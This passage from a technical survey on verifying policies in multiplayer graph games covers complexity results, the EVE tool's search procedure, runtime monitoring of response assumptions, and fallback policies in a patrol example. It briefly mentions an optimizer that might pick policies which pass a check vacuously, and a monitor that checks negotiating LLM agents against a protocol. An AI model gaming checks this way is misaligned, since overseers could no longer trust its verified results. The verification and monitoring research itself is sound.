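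As with a single response, checking a policy in these games is easier than finding one. Bruyère and Raskin compare the two tasks for participants who want to reach a target at the lowest cost. Checking a policy against Nash responses is coNP-complete. Finding a policy that passes is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the time needed can grow exponentially, and they leave open whether any algorithm can do it with two or more followers. Against Pareto-optimal responses, checking a policy is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and finding one is harder still.

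An empty response set is a danger here too. Brice and colleagues point out that when participants maximize average payoffs, a policy may leave them with no subgame-perfect response, and the usual definition then accepts the policy. An optimizer rewarded for passing the check might even select such policies. Brice discusses this problem under the heading "the temptation of chaos" in his doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25). The proposed remedy is to use approximate equilibria to check the policy against responses that are as rational as possible. This makes checking somewhat harder for average payoffs and changes nothing for goals where a rational response always exists.

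### Tools

The best-known tool for LTL goals is EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), which *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes. To check that a specification holds in every Nash equilibrium, it searches for one that breaks the specification:

1. Choose a set of participants and suppose that they are the ones who achieve their goals.
2. For each of the others, find the situations in which the rest could block that participant's goal for good. Delete every other situation, along with any move that would let the participant escape to one.
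3. In what remains, look for a path on which all the chosen participants achieve their goals and the specification fails.
4. Repeat this for every other set of participants.

Any path that EVE finds in step 3 is a counterexample, and EVE also produces the strategies that lead to it. If EVE finds no path, either the specification holds in every equilibrium or there is no equilibrium.

The running time is polynomial in the number of situations, exponential in the number of participants and doubly exponential in the length of their goals. Ten participants give 1,024 sets to try, and thirty give about a billion. A market with a handful of generators may be small enough to check, but a town of separate households isn't, unless the modeller can group them. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* reports that EVE outperformed two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, as the systems grew. PRALINE doesn't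 accept LTL goals, and MCMAS supports only strategies without memory.

The prototype by Bruyère and colleagues for Pareto-optimal responses ran on a single laptop. They tested it on the random graphs, which had 6 to 15 follower goals, and on thousands of linked copies of the traffic crossing, where the running time stayed low as long as the number of goals didn't grow. These demonstrations are useful, but a network of identical crossings is much more regular than a real city.

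Newer tools address related problems. ATL*AS (2025) verifies what groups of agents can bring about, whether or not doing so is in their interest. PRISM-games 3.0, which *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites, handles equilibria in games that involve chance.

### Watching the response assumption in use

Each of these proofs shows that the specification holds if the response is in the set. Once the policy is in force, the policy-maker can check whether responses are in the set by recording what participants do. For each response, a monitor can compute how much worse it was for the participant than the best response, according to the model, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds δ. The data come from meters for a tariff, and from generators' offers and estimated costs for a market rule.

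The closest existing work, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), describes software that checks messages between negotiating AI agents as they send them, to make sure they follow the agreed protocol. This is faster than a proof about all possible states, but less complete. Monitoring best responses is harder because an agent can follow the protocol and still make a terrible offer, so the monitor would also need a model of the agent's objectives.

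Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a verifier should keep comparing the world model with the real environment, and that a shrinking safety margin should trigger more data collection or a better model. In one of his examples, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should treat that route as uncertified. The same should apply to a tariff far outside the range households have experienced. The paper sets out a research agenda and has no test results yet.

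A response outside the set doesn't prove that the specification has failed. It does show that the proof no longer applies, and the policy-maker then needs to do three things:

1. Stop relying on the certificate for the current policy.
2. Switch to a fallback policy that the verifier has already checked against a larger response set, ideally against everything that participants are able to do.
3. Enlarge the response set to include what happened, and repeat the check before returning to the old policy or adopting a new one.

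Suppose the defender in the two-target game uses c = 0.75 with a certificate for δ = 0.6, and an attack comes at A. According to the model, the attacker gave up 0.75 by attacking there. He may have been careless, or A may be worth more to him than the analyst thought. c = 0.78 would pass a new check with δ = 0.9, which allows for moderate errors of either kind. In the meantime, the safest fallback is c = 10/11, but it only guarantees a loss of at most 0.91. With one patrol, no fallback can guarantee a loss of at most 0.8, so the defender has to accept a higher limit temporarily or pay for a second patrol.

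If the specification concerns an average, the monitor can tolerate a few violations. At c = 0.75, the average loss stays within 0.8 as long as no more than 2.9 per cent of attacks come at A. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the defender would need to see about 104 independent attacks in a row at B. A retailer with 1,000 customers can collect that much evidence in an hour, if the customers act independently, but an airport never will. If the specification is that no household ends up without heating, the monitor may raise the alarm only after a household has lost its heating.

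Participants may also learn how the monitor works. If a single attack on A makes the defender switch to c = 10/11 for good, the attacker gives up 0.75 once and then gets 2.73 from every attack on B instead of 2.25. After two attacks on B he is better off, and the defender's loss is back at 0.91. The fallback is part of the policy, so the verifier has to check it together with the normal schedule, as two states of the same machine. That check would reject the permanent switch. If the defender instead returns to c = 0.75 after one further attack, the attacker gives up 0.75 and gains only 0.48, so he no longer benefits from triggering the fallback.
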